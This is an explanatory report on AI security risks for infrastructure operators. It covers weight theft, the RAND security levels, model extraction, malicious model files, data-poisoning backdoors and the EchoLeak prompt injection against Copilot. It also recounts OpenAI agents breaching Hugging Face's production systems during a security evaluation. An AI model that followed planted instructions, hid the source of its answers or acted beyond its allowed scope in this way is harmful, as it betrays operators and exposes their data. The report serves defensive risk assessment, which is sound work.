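*Securing AI Model Weights*, the standard study of the subject, published by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs suitable computers and the model's architecture, the plan for how the tables fit together, but RAND thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the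 weights.

A developer can't revoke stolen weights the way a server can refuse an old password, because nothing checks a weights file before it runs. Encryption protects a stolen file only if the thief doesn't also get the key. Even if the developer retires the model and trains another, the stolen copy remains just as capable.

The thief can also remove the model's refusals. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on models with published weights "effectively meaningless", because users run the models on their own machines and can change them. The same is true of a stolen copy. RAND sees no value in guarding any particular copy of a model that is already public.

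### Recovering one layer through the public interface

The term "model stealing" also covers attacks in which nobody copies the model's file. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered part of several commercial models by sending ordinary queries to the paid interface and analyzing the results.

The attack exploits the model's last step, which multiplies a list of numbers representing the text so far by a table called the projection matrix. This produces one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the list has 1,024 numbers, every set of 50,000 scores is a mixture of the table's 1,024 columns. An attacker who gathers the scores for many random prompts will therefore find that, after 1,024 sets, each new one is a combination of earlier sets. The number of sets gathered before this happens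 is the length of the list. Standard linear algebra then recovers the table, apart from a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the scores.

For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole projection matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and confirmed that their internal vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers respectively. They also found the exact vector length for gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its matrix would cost under $2,000 in queries. The projection matrix is only a model's last layer. The attack did not recover the other layers, and a model cannot be run without them. The result still shows that an attacker can use a model's interface to recover exact internal values that its owner meant to keep secret. Most of the experts RAND interviewed agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI, including this one, was very uncertain.

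### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model has different weights that produce similar answers, and the stronger model's weights are not copied. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

*Can't Hide Behind the API*, an academic paper from 2024, tested how well outsiders could copy commercial embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a list of numbers so that a search program can find passages with similar meaning. The researchers started from BERT, a public model, and trained copies that accurately imitated embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere at modest cost. The paper warns that an attacker could study such a copy to find wording that moves a passage up the search results, and could expect the same wording to work on the original. This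 matters for prompt injection because, if a utility's assistant searches a document store, a planted document can mislead the assistant only if the search retrieves that document.

Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface as early as 2024, according to Just Security. The White House took up the complaint in April (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

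On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory. MeriTalk reports that it names six companies and alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that these campaigns form the core of the companies' AI development strategy. TechRadar reports that China's embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations.

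The figures measure how much the companies allegedly took, not how much their models gained from it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. It bases its complaint on fraud and broken terms of service, since distillation itself is legitimate. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard practice begins. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the American plan to stop distillation will worry the Chinese laboratories.

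WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) passed the advisory on to the water sector two days after its release. A water utility can do little about distillation, because the queries go to the developers' servers. The advisory is more useful to a utility choosing a cheap model. Axios reports the White House's argument that distillation can remove guardrails, so the buyer has a reason to test the model's safeguards rather than assume they match those of the model it imitates.

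### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's study of how to keep model weights from being copied draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software and using stolen passwords to bribery, hidden devices and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets, though mostly to steal other things.

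The researchers then sorted attackers into five categories by the people, time and money behind an operation, and described a security level meant to stop each one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study on protecting research know-how, uses the same five categories.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Effort behind one operation | Some of what the level adds |
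|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor log-in, regular updates, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside reviews |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
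| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output, specialised hardware for outside connections, four layers |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND deliberately departed from frameworks such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which leave each organisation to set its own requirements. Its researchers argue that organisations can then reach "wildly different conceptions" of adequate security, which matters when a theft would harm people outside the organisation. The levels are based on expert judgement rather than test attacks on developers at each level. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that level 3 would stop every attacker, while others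 believed that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

RAND made eight urgent recommendations. It said developers should plan specifically for weight theft, keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, harden the software through which people use them, and run an insider-threat programme. They should also build several layers of defence, hire outside specialists to attempt realistic thefts, and adopt confidential computing, in which the processor protects data while working on it. RAND thought most of these steps were feasible within about a year. In 2024 no leading developer had fully carried them out, and RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. It expected the missing measures to take perhaps five years to develop.

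Progress since then is hard to judge from outside. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter protection for the weights of Claude Opus 4, including early limits on outbound bandwidth. The protection was aimed at criminal groups and similar attackers, and Anthropic did not claim it would stop states. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that developers do not publicly state which RAND level they meet. Customers who want to compare suppliers therefore have to ask each one directly. The speaker adds that some researchers still keep weights on their own laptops, which even RAND's second level prohibits. In 2026 a group of specialists published a first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for reaching the top level.

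### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Frontier models are large, so a defender can slow the theft of their weights by limiting outbound bandwidth. Sending one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

RAND suggests a much lower limit, such as 400 kilobytes an hour, for servers on which researchers may run any code alongside the weights. It also proposes keeping total yearly output below 1% of the model's size. The table applies the three speeds to four files.

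| File | 100 megabits a second | 1 megabit a second | 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days | 285 years |
| The same model at 4 bits per weight, 250 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 71 years |
| Small model, 14 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 31 hours | 4 years |
| The same small model at 4 bits, 3.5 gigabytes | 5 minutes | 8 hours | 1 year |

The limit gives staff more time to stop a theft. An intruder who needs 22 hours can start on a Friday evening and finish before anyone returns on Monday. If the copying takes 93 days, staff may patch the hole, reset the stolen account or notice the traffic. A steady megabit a second adds up to 10.8 gigabytes a day. If a utility's own assistant sends 10,000 replies a day at two kilobytes each, its normal output is 20 megabytes, so the stolen data would be more than 500 times larger, though this helps only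 if someone is monitoring the traffic.

A large supplier cannot cap its whole service this tightly. Streaming text to 100,000 people at once, at 25 bytes a second each, takes 20 megabits a second, and a thief using that capacity could copy the terabyte in under five days. The supplier therefore has to limit the machines that hold the weights, and let only the text of replies pass from them to the rest of the service. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this idea, with some calling it an incredibly useful measure that barely affects legitimate work and others considering it ineffective and very disruptive.

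### What gets around a limit

Compression is the simplest way around such limits. Models often still work well when each weight is stored in four bits instead of 16, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size. Some large models also consist of many sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token, and RAND warns that a thief might gain dangerous capabilities from a quarter of the weights. RAND advises setting limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than the stored file, but says this approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

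A thief can copy weights slowly, too. One megabit a second moves nearly four terabytes in a year, and RAND reports that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years. A thief can also spread the copying over several accounts. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each have a gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts in total. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take out a 250-gigabyte copy in five months. That would be difficult, but the example shows why a developer should cap total output as well as each researcher's.

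A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying model weights out on a drive, so RAND's higher security levels include guards, searches for hidden devices and a ban on unauthorised equipment near the machines. The limit also doesn't help if an engineer has left a second copy of the weights on a less protected server.

### Leaks on the public record

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Many people outside Meta already had the files, so the leak didn't require breaking into the company. RAND counts this as the only clear case of an irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

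RAND lists a second, arguable case. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and said that an employee of an early-access customer had released a compressed version of an older model. In both cases the weights leaked through people the developer had allowed to have them, so even the strongest defences at the developer's own data centre would not have prevented the leaks.

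By late October 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with passing AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies, as Axios notes, but trade secrets are a broader category than weights. In May 2026 attackers probed the public systems of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to try to reach frontier models. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) reports that METR found no evidence that they obtained non-public data.

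The absence of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a developer that discovers a theft has commercial reasons not to disclose it. National security experts told RAND that most of the sophisticated state operations they knew of had never become public.

### What an infrastructure operator has to protect

A utility that rents its assistant over the internet has no weights to steal, but thieves can steal its access key, the secret code that lets its software use the supplier's model. In March 2026 thieves took such a key from METR through a misconfigured server and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks, according to SC Media. METR was slow to notice because its normal use was heavy and the key had no spending limit. A utility can cancel a stolen key as it would a stolen password, and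 it can reduce the damage by setting a spending limit and an alert for unusual use.

Some operators will prefer to run a model on their own machines, perhaps to keep plant data on site or to avoid a supplier's restrictions. CBS News describes how the AI platform Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to investigate a break-in because the safeguards on closed models misclassified its analysis as an attack. An operator that runs its own model must also protect the server. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service, which recorded more than 127,000 outside requests. One attacker sent it instructions for a complete hacking agent, which was to scan for targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency miners for up to 100,000 steps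 without human approval. The attackers wanted to use the model at its owner's expense and did not need to copy its weights.

The weights become worth protecting when the operator trains them further on its own material. The utility might, for example, train a public model on twenty years of maintenance reports, alarm logs and operating procedures. Language models can reproduce parts of their training text word for word, especially passages that occur often, so the tuned model may reveal alarm thresholds, valve names or the steps for isolating a pumping station. A thief with the file can query it for months without leaving a trace in the utility's logs. The thief could also compare its answers with the public model's to help identify which knowledge came from the plant.

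A bandwidth limit gives such a model little protection. Engineers often tune a public model by training a small add-on file, called an adapter, without changing the original weights. An intruder could copy a 200-megabyte adapter in 27 minutes at 1 megabit a second, and in three weeks even at RAND's 400 kilobytes an hour. The utility should rely instead on the measures in RAND's first two levels, such as encryption, a short list of people with access, a record of every copy and a ban on laptop copies. The access rules also protect the model's behaviour, which an intruder could change by replacing the file.

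The utility can avoid much of the problem by not training on sensitive records. If it keeps them in a document store that the assistant can search, staff can restrict who opens a file or delete it, which they cannot do for individual records in a tuned model's weights. The assistant can still leak data in other ways, but the utility knows where the records are.

### Whether the supplier alone should worry

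For a utility that rents its model, weight theft is mostly a matter for the company that supplies the model. The utility cannot inspect the supplier's data centre, its own controls would not stop the theft, and the supplier loses its investment in the model. RAND also addresses its recommendations to AI developers.

A theft from the supplier could still affect the utility. An attacker who has the weights can test millions of wordings of a malicious prompt without risking detection on the supplier's service, and can calculate how each change shifts the model's response. This advantage has shrunk because attackers can already practise on strong public models. Moonshot claims that its open-weight Kimi K3 performs at the frontier level in some categories, according to CBS News. An attack that works on one model often works on another, though less reliably than on an exact copy. A utility would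 therefore want its contract to require the supplier to report a theft promptly, so that the utility can tighten the assistant's permissions or move to a different model.

The manager's argument fails when the supplier installs a closed model on the utility's own servers. RAND lists this as one of the five settings in which developers need to protect weights, and the Mistral leak came through a customer. The utility then holds a file that may be worth far more to a foreign state than anything else on its network. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure, and infers that the security requirements on those sectors do not reliably keep states out. The utility should ask the supplier which of RAND's levels the installation has to meet. If it has to meet level 4, renting the model over the internet is almost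 certainly safer.

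## Since 2024: compromised models and AI software in the supply chain

Few utilities could train a model from scratch, so a utility that runs one on its own machines usually downloads it from a public hub, a website where companies and individuals publish models. Hugging Face, the largest hub, offers over 2.5 million models to 13 million users, according to *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026).

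Suppose an engineer at the water utility wants a small model that sorts alarm messages from pumping stations by urgency. She finds one on the hub, installs the software library that its page recommends, and loads the model on a server in the office network. An attacker could have interfered at several points. The model file may also contain malicious code. Someone may have altered the weights so that the model misbehaves when a particular trigger appears in its input, or planted text in its training data. The library may be malicious, or intruders may have broken into the hub.

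### Programs inside model files

A developer saves a trained model's tables of numbers to a file, and the user's software rebuilds them from that file. Most developers work in Python, whose built-in method for saving objects is pickle. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding the saved object, and the loading software carries them out in order. A step can call almost any function on the user's computer. Developers need this freedom to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use it to start a program.

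That program runs as soon as the engineer loads the model, with the same access as her account. The rest of the file can still produce a working model, so she may not notice anything wrong.

Security researchers have warned about pickle since 2011, but the format is still common, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). In March 2025 the team examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories (project folders) with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 44.9% contained a pickle model. Repositories that offered only pickle models had more than 400 million downloads a month in total.

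### How many files are malicious

Two studies from 2024 searched Hugging Face for malicious files. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) built a scanner and ran it for three months on a copy of the hub kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The scanner took each file apart without running it, picked out suspicious functions and traced what the code did with them, for example whether it collected passwords and then opened a network connection. Researchers reviewed the results by hand.

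A scan of 705,991 model repositories and 176,386 datasets found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. Datasets could include scripts that ran when a user loaded them. Some of the malicious code gave an outsider remote control of the user's machine, and one script stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. Other files were harmless experiments by security researchers. About 133,000 of the model repositories contained no model, so the rate was roughly one malicious model per 6,300 repositories that did.

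For *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) loaded 12,973 models inside a container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer, and recorded each request the files made to the operating system. Their tool flagged 86 files, of which 72 were harmless and 14 malicious. Nine of the 14 opened a connection that let an outsider run commands on the machine. The other five did trivial things such as listing files or opening a web browser, and looked like experiments with the technique.

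That is one in about 930, almost seven times the rate in the larger scan. The samples and methods differ, so the gap is little help in judging which rate is right. Neither study weighted its count by downloads. An engineer who sticks to well-known publishers probably faces a much lower risk than either rate suggests, while someone looking for an obscure model for an unusual task may face a higher one.

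### Scanners on the hub

Hugging Face scans uploads for pickle files that call suspicious functions and shows a warning on the model's page. Casey and colleagues found that it had flagged only 38% of the 13,466 files they classed as unsafe. That figure understates the scanner's performance, because about a third of those files were in the NumPy and ONNX formats, which Zhao and colleagues rate as unable to carry injected code. The scanner flagged about 60% of the files in this set that used pickle or a format built on it.

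A flag also gives the engineer little information, because it shows only that the file calls a listed function, as many harmless models do. Kellas and colleagues describe a popular language model with more than a million downloads that carried such a warning. They had to read its operations and the source code of the library that made it to establish that it was harmless, and no engineer will do that for every download.

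Attackers can also avoid the listed functions. Kellas and colleagues got two test models past two leading scanners, and in 2026 Pradhan and colleagues produced test files that evaded scanners, the checks on four hubs and the restricted loader described below. An operator can use a scanner to reject crude attacks, but a clean result doesn't mean a file is safe.

### Files that cannot carry code

The better remedy is a file format that doesn't store instructions. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, holds a description of the tables followed by the numbers in them. The loading software only reads the numbers into memory, so opening the file cannot start a program. Independent auditors have examined the format.

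The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), its guidance on AI supply chains, recommends such formats wherever possible and finds that they rarely have significant downsides. But Casey and colleagues think Safetensors is impractical for many developers because it cannot store a model's architecture or the state of an unfinished training run. That matters to people who build models, but an operator that wants to run a finished model seldom needs the training state and can get the architecture from a standard library, so the Directorate's advice holds for the utility.

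Software may load a model from an unsafe pickle file even when a safe format is available. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it so that older software still works. In the survey by Kellas and colleagues, repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. Engineers have to make sure that their software opens the safetensors file.

PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building models, has a restricted loader for models that exist only in pickle format. The loader permits only a short list of functions and has been the default since November 2024. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model the loader would block. Some libraries therefore turn the restriction off, so an engineer who follows their instructions loses the protection without choosing to.

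Kellas and colleagues built a loader that uses a library's source code to work out which functions its models legitimately need. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. That is a good result, but the harmless models that fail to load would still put pressure on users to switch the protection off.

The utility can also open an unfamiliar file on an isolated machine that has no network connection, no stored passwords and nothing else of value on it. If the model loads, the engineer can save it again as safetensors and move only the new file to the server. Isolation is better at containing a malicious program than at detecting one, since the program can stay inactive until it reaches a machine worth attacking. Conversion also preserves any fault that someone has trained into the weights.

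### Weights that respond to a signal

A backdoor makes a model misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in the input and behave normally otherwise. The utility's alarm model might rank every message correctly except those containing a certain phrase, which it would mark as routine. A scanner that looks for malicious code would not detect the backdoor, because the model file contains no program.

An attacker can create a backdoor in two ways. The first is to train a good public model further on chosen examples and publish the result under a trusted name. Zhao and colleagues describe attackers who obtain such names by taking over reputable accounts with leaked passwords, or by registering the abandoned names of respected organisations. The second is data poisoning, which usually means planting documents where a developer will collect training text.

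Poisoning used to look impractical for large models because earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, the attacker would need more documents to poison a larger model. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on an amount of text suited to its size. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models, and repeated each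 combination three times, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents amounted to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The researchers measured success by comparing how improbable the output was, token by token, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of 50 on their scale as a visible breakdown, and the poisoned models' scores rose by more than 200.

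The number of documents also determined the outcome in smaller experiments. In one, the researchers trained a public model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. In another, they further trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Adding more clean examples to that training made little difference.

The experiment undermines the idea that a huge training set dilutes poisoned documents, but it does not show that 250 web pages would corrupt a leading commercial model. The largest model tested was much smaller than those, producing gibberish is a harmless behaviour that is easy to teach, and an attacker would still have to get the documents into the developer's training data.

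The result is directly relevant to a utility that trains a public model further on its own maintenance reports. Contractors wrote many of those reports, and a dishonest contractor could plant text in them. The size of a twenty-year archive would not by itself protect the utility. However, Souly and colleagues caution that there has been less research on how practical attacks are at this later stage of training than on attacks through the public web.

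### Libraries and other software

The engineer's model also needs software to run it, and that software usually depends on dozens of other packages by different people. The Australian Signals Directorate reports critical flaws in several major AI libraries that attackers could use to steal access keys or run their own programs. In 2024 attackers compromised a published AI library so that installing it also installed cryptocurrency-mining software on users' machines. Attackers also publish packages with names one letter different from popular ones to catch people who mistype.

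Operators know this kind of attack from ordinary software, and the same controls work against it. The utility can keep a list of approved packages and versions, check each one against the publisher's record before installing it, and test updates before they reach a live server. AI projects make these controls harder to maintain because developers release new versions often and engineers want the latest. Connectors that link a model to company data can also be malicious or faulty, like any other package.

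### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that intruders had got into part of the company's production systems through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers process the datasets that people upload, and this one exploited two weaknesses to run its own code on a processing machine. One weakness was in a feature for loading datasets that include their own code, the same general kind of feature behind the scripts that Zhao and colleagues had examined two years earlier.

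From that machine, the intruders took control of the underlying server, collected credentials for the company's cloud services, and spread to several internal groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face found that AI agents had carried out the whole operation, in more than 17,000 recorded actions, but did not yet know whose agents they were. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its models, which it had been running through a security evaluation.

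People who had downloaded models urgently needed to know whether the intruders had changed them. Hugging Face's first notice reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). The company had also checked its published software packages and found them clean. A longer report, 23 pages according to Fortune (2026), followed later in July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the agents read five customer datasets, apparently connected with two collections of hacking exercises. The only customer records they read were technical data about searches.

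Those findings are reassuring, within limits. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no unauthorised package does not show that the intruders were unable to publish one, and that the reviewed logs show only what they recorded. An intruder who could replace a popular model would reach every organisation that downloaded it afterwards, so it matters a great deal to customers whether the intruders had that ability, even if they did not use it. Customers had to take the company's word that they did not.

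Hugging Face advised users to replace their account access keys (tokens) and review recent activity, and promised to contact affected customers and partners directly. When OpenAI asked it on 20 July to revoke the credentials that the agents had taken, Hugging Face had already done so, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* describes an earlier breach in which intruders may also have obtained secrets that users had stored in Spaces.

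The advice protected accounts but gave a utility no way to check independently that the alarm model it downloaded that month was the one the publisher had uploaded.

### What a valid signature proves

A hash, a short string calculated from a file, makes part of that check possible. Changing a single weight changes the hash. If the utility records the hash of every model it approves, it can later tell whether a new copy matches. A hash published on the hub's page is less useful, because an intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace the hash too.

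A digital signature adds the publisher's identity. The publisher hashes the file and combines the hash with a private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file has not changed since signing and that the signer held the private key. If the publisher keeps that key away from the hub, an intruder on the hub cannot forge the signature.

| What went wrong | Result of the signature check |
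|---|---|
| An intruder altered the model on the hub after the publisher signed it | Fails |
| A thief stole the publisher's key and signed an altered model | Passes |
| The publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned documents | Passes |
| The publisher built in a backdoor on purpose | Passes |

The third row is the difficult one for an operator that deals only with reputable suppliers. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the poison was in the data before training finished. An honest developer would unknowingly sign the backdoored model, and the signature check would confirm that the utility had received the model the developer signed. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly warns that verifying data compares a file with its source and does not detect changes made before publication.

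Signatures are still worth having, because tampering on a hub or in transit is a real risk and signatures are easy to check. But an auditor who sees "signature verified" in the utility's file learns only who published the model, not how it behaves.

### Ingredient lists and registers

A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program, so when a flaw in one component becomes public, the operator can find every system that uses it. A bill of materials for AI also lists the model a developer started from, the sources of its training data and its known limitations.

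The Directorate's October 2025 guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, described these AI lists as emerging. The March 2026 update advises organisations to require and maintain them, and to keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved (Australian Signals Directorate (2025), as updated). Seven agencies, from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, joined the Directorate for the update.

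In July 2026, such a list would have let a utility's staff look up which of their models came from Hugging Face and when, and check those first. It would help much less against poisoning, because a supplier could truthfully list "public web pages" as a data source whether or not those pages included 250 poisoned documents. Suppliers also write these lists themselves, so a list would not reveal a backdoor that the supplier was hiding.

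The guidance covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services. For each risk, it suggests a question operators can ask suppliers, such as how they know that nobody has tampered with their training data. Each organisation decides which measures to adopt, so the guidance can inform a risk assessment but sets no minimum requirements. Supplier duties under Australian law are separate.

The October 2025 text cited research that found around 25% of organisations had fallen victim to data poisoning. The March 2026 revision says only that several had. The Directorate does not explain the change, but a rate that high is hard to believe for an attack that victims can seldom detect. The figure is not reliable enough to quote as an established rate, though older summaries may still repeat it.

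### Looking for a trigger nobody knows

The March 2026 guidance recommends testing a model at the start and periodically afterwards, and comparing the results with what the operator expects. Such tests catch a model that has become generally worse, and attacks that degrade a whole category of answers. For the alarm model, the engineer could run ten thousand old messages through it and compare its rankings with what the operators on duty decided.

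A backdoored model can pass that test perfectly, because none of the old messages contains the trigger. The engineer also cannot try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and trying a million a second would take about four years. The trigger may be longer than that, and she would also have to recognise the misbehaviour when it occurred.

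Souly and colleagues also tried phrases that resembled the real trigger and found that the models they examined usually ignored them. A tester who guesses a trigger almost correctly will therefore usually see normal behaviour. Souly and colleagues warn that standard evaluations can miss backdoors for this reason.

Monitoring a model in use has a better chance of finding a backdoor, since the attacker gains nothing until the trigger appears. The guidance suggests watching for outlying outputs. It also describes comparing models trained on different data, since a backdoor in one is unlikely to be in the others and staff could investigate a sudden disagreement. At the utility, a second model from another developer could rank the same alarms. The Directorate concedes that this takes more resources and may not be practical where the risk is low. Models trained on the same web pages may also share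 a backdoor.

### Why there is no patch

A backdoor, like prompt injection, leaves the supplier with no faulty line of code to correct.

Training adjusts all of a model's weights together, so the association between a backdoor's trigger and the misbehaviour is spread across billions of weights that also produce the model's useful answers. Even a supplier that knew a model was poisoned could not, with established methods, delete the backdoor and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

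The supplier's remaining options are less precise. It can keep training the model on clean text in the hope that the association fades. Souly and colleagues did this for at least 1,700 further steps after planting a backdoor that made a model switch languages. The backdoor weakened only slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents. The Directorate also mentions removing some of a model's weights, compressing it or training it further on a particular task. It says these methods reduce some attacks but often worsen performance, and describes them mainly as a way to disrupt malicious code hidden among the weights.

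Whichever method the supplier tries, nobody can confirm that it worked without knowing the trigger. If investigators recover the trigger, they can test for it, and the utility can block messages that contain it while waiting for a replacement. If they don't, the sensible course is to withdraw the model. The registry of approved versions helps only if it includes a version from before the poisoning, and the operator may not be able to tell when the poisoning happened.

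The utility can still decide how much a wrong answer from the model could affect. If the alarm model only changes the order of messages on a screen, and the plant's fixed alarms for high water levels and low pressure sound regardless of its ranking, a hidden trigger can delay a response but cannot silence those alarms. If the model controls which alarms operators see, whoever planted the trigger can choose a moment when they see none.

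## Since 2025: AI assistants connected to company data and systems

The harm a hijacked or faulty model can do depends on what the operator has connected it to. The water utility's maintenance assistant reads contractors' email, searches plant records and creates work orders. Since 2025, researchers and criminals have taken company data through connections like these, using planted text or only a stolen token.

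### What an integration consists of

An integration needs an identity, a set of permissions, a connector and a route by which output leaves.

The identity can be an account that the operator creates for the assistant, or an access token, a string of characters that software presents instead of a password. Suppose a planner signs up for an AI service with her work account. Google or Microsoft shows her the permissions the service is requesting, such as reading her email, and issues it a token when she clicks "Allow", usually through a standard called OAuth. She enters her password and log-in code once. After that, the service can use the token without her, and so can anyone who steals it. The token's permissions determine what it gives access to. A service that only needs her calendar may also request access to her email and files, and a hurried employee may accept it all.

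The connector passes requests between the model and the other system. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format that Anthropic published in 2024. A program called an MCP server provides access to a system, such as the plant records, and lists the available tools, with each tool's name, inputs and a description in ordinary language. The assistant's software adds this list to the model's context. When the model requests a tool, the server carries out the request with the credentials it holds and returns the result.

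Data can leave through an obvious route, such as a tool that sends email, or one that is easy to miss, such as a picture in the assistant's answer. A browser loads a picture by sending a request to the address where it is stored, and that address can contain other text. If it contains an alarm code, the browser sends the code to whoever runs that site.

When all four parts are in place, an outsider can use the assistant as a confused deputy. The outsider doesn't need an account at the utility because the assistant already has one.

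### EchoLeak: one email and no click

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and messages. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal company data through it by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

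The email read like an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's filter for planted instructions let it through. It had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question about work and Copilot's search retrieved the email along with internal files. The model then had the attacker's instructions and the company's data in the same context, and it produced an answer containing an image whose URL included sensitive details from the files.

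Two more safeguards should have stopped the data from leaving. Microsoft's software removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed a less common way of writing them. The employee's browser would load pictures only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server and passed on the data. At most the employee saw a broken picture. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so the answer did not reveal its source.

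Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. The company said that customers did not have to do anything and that it knew of no attacks on them, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

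An operator's patching programme could not have helped, because there was nothing to install and the flaw entered the catalogue only after Microsoft had fixed it. For about four months after Microsoft learned of the flaw, customers did not know about it, and a company's exposure depended on how much Copilot could read.

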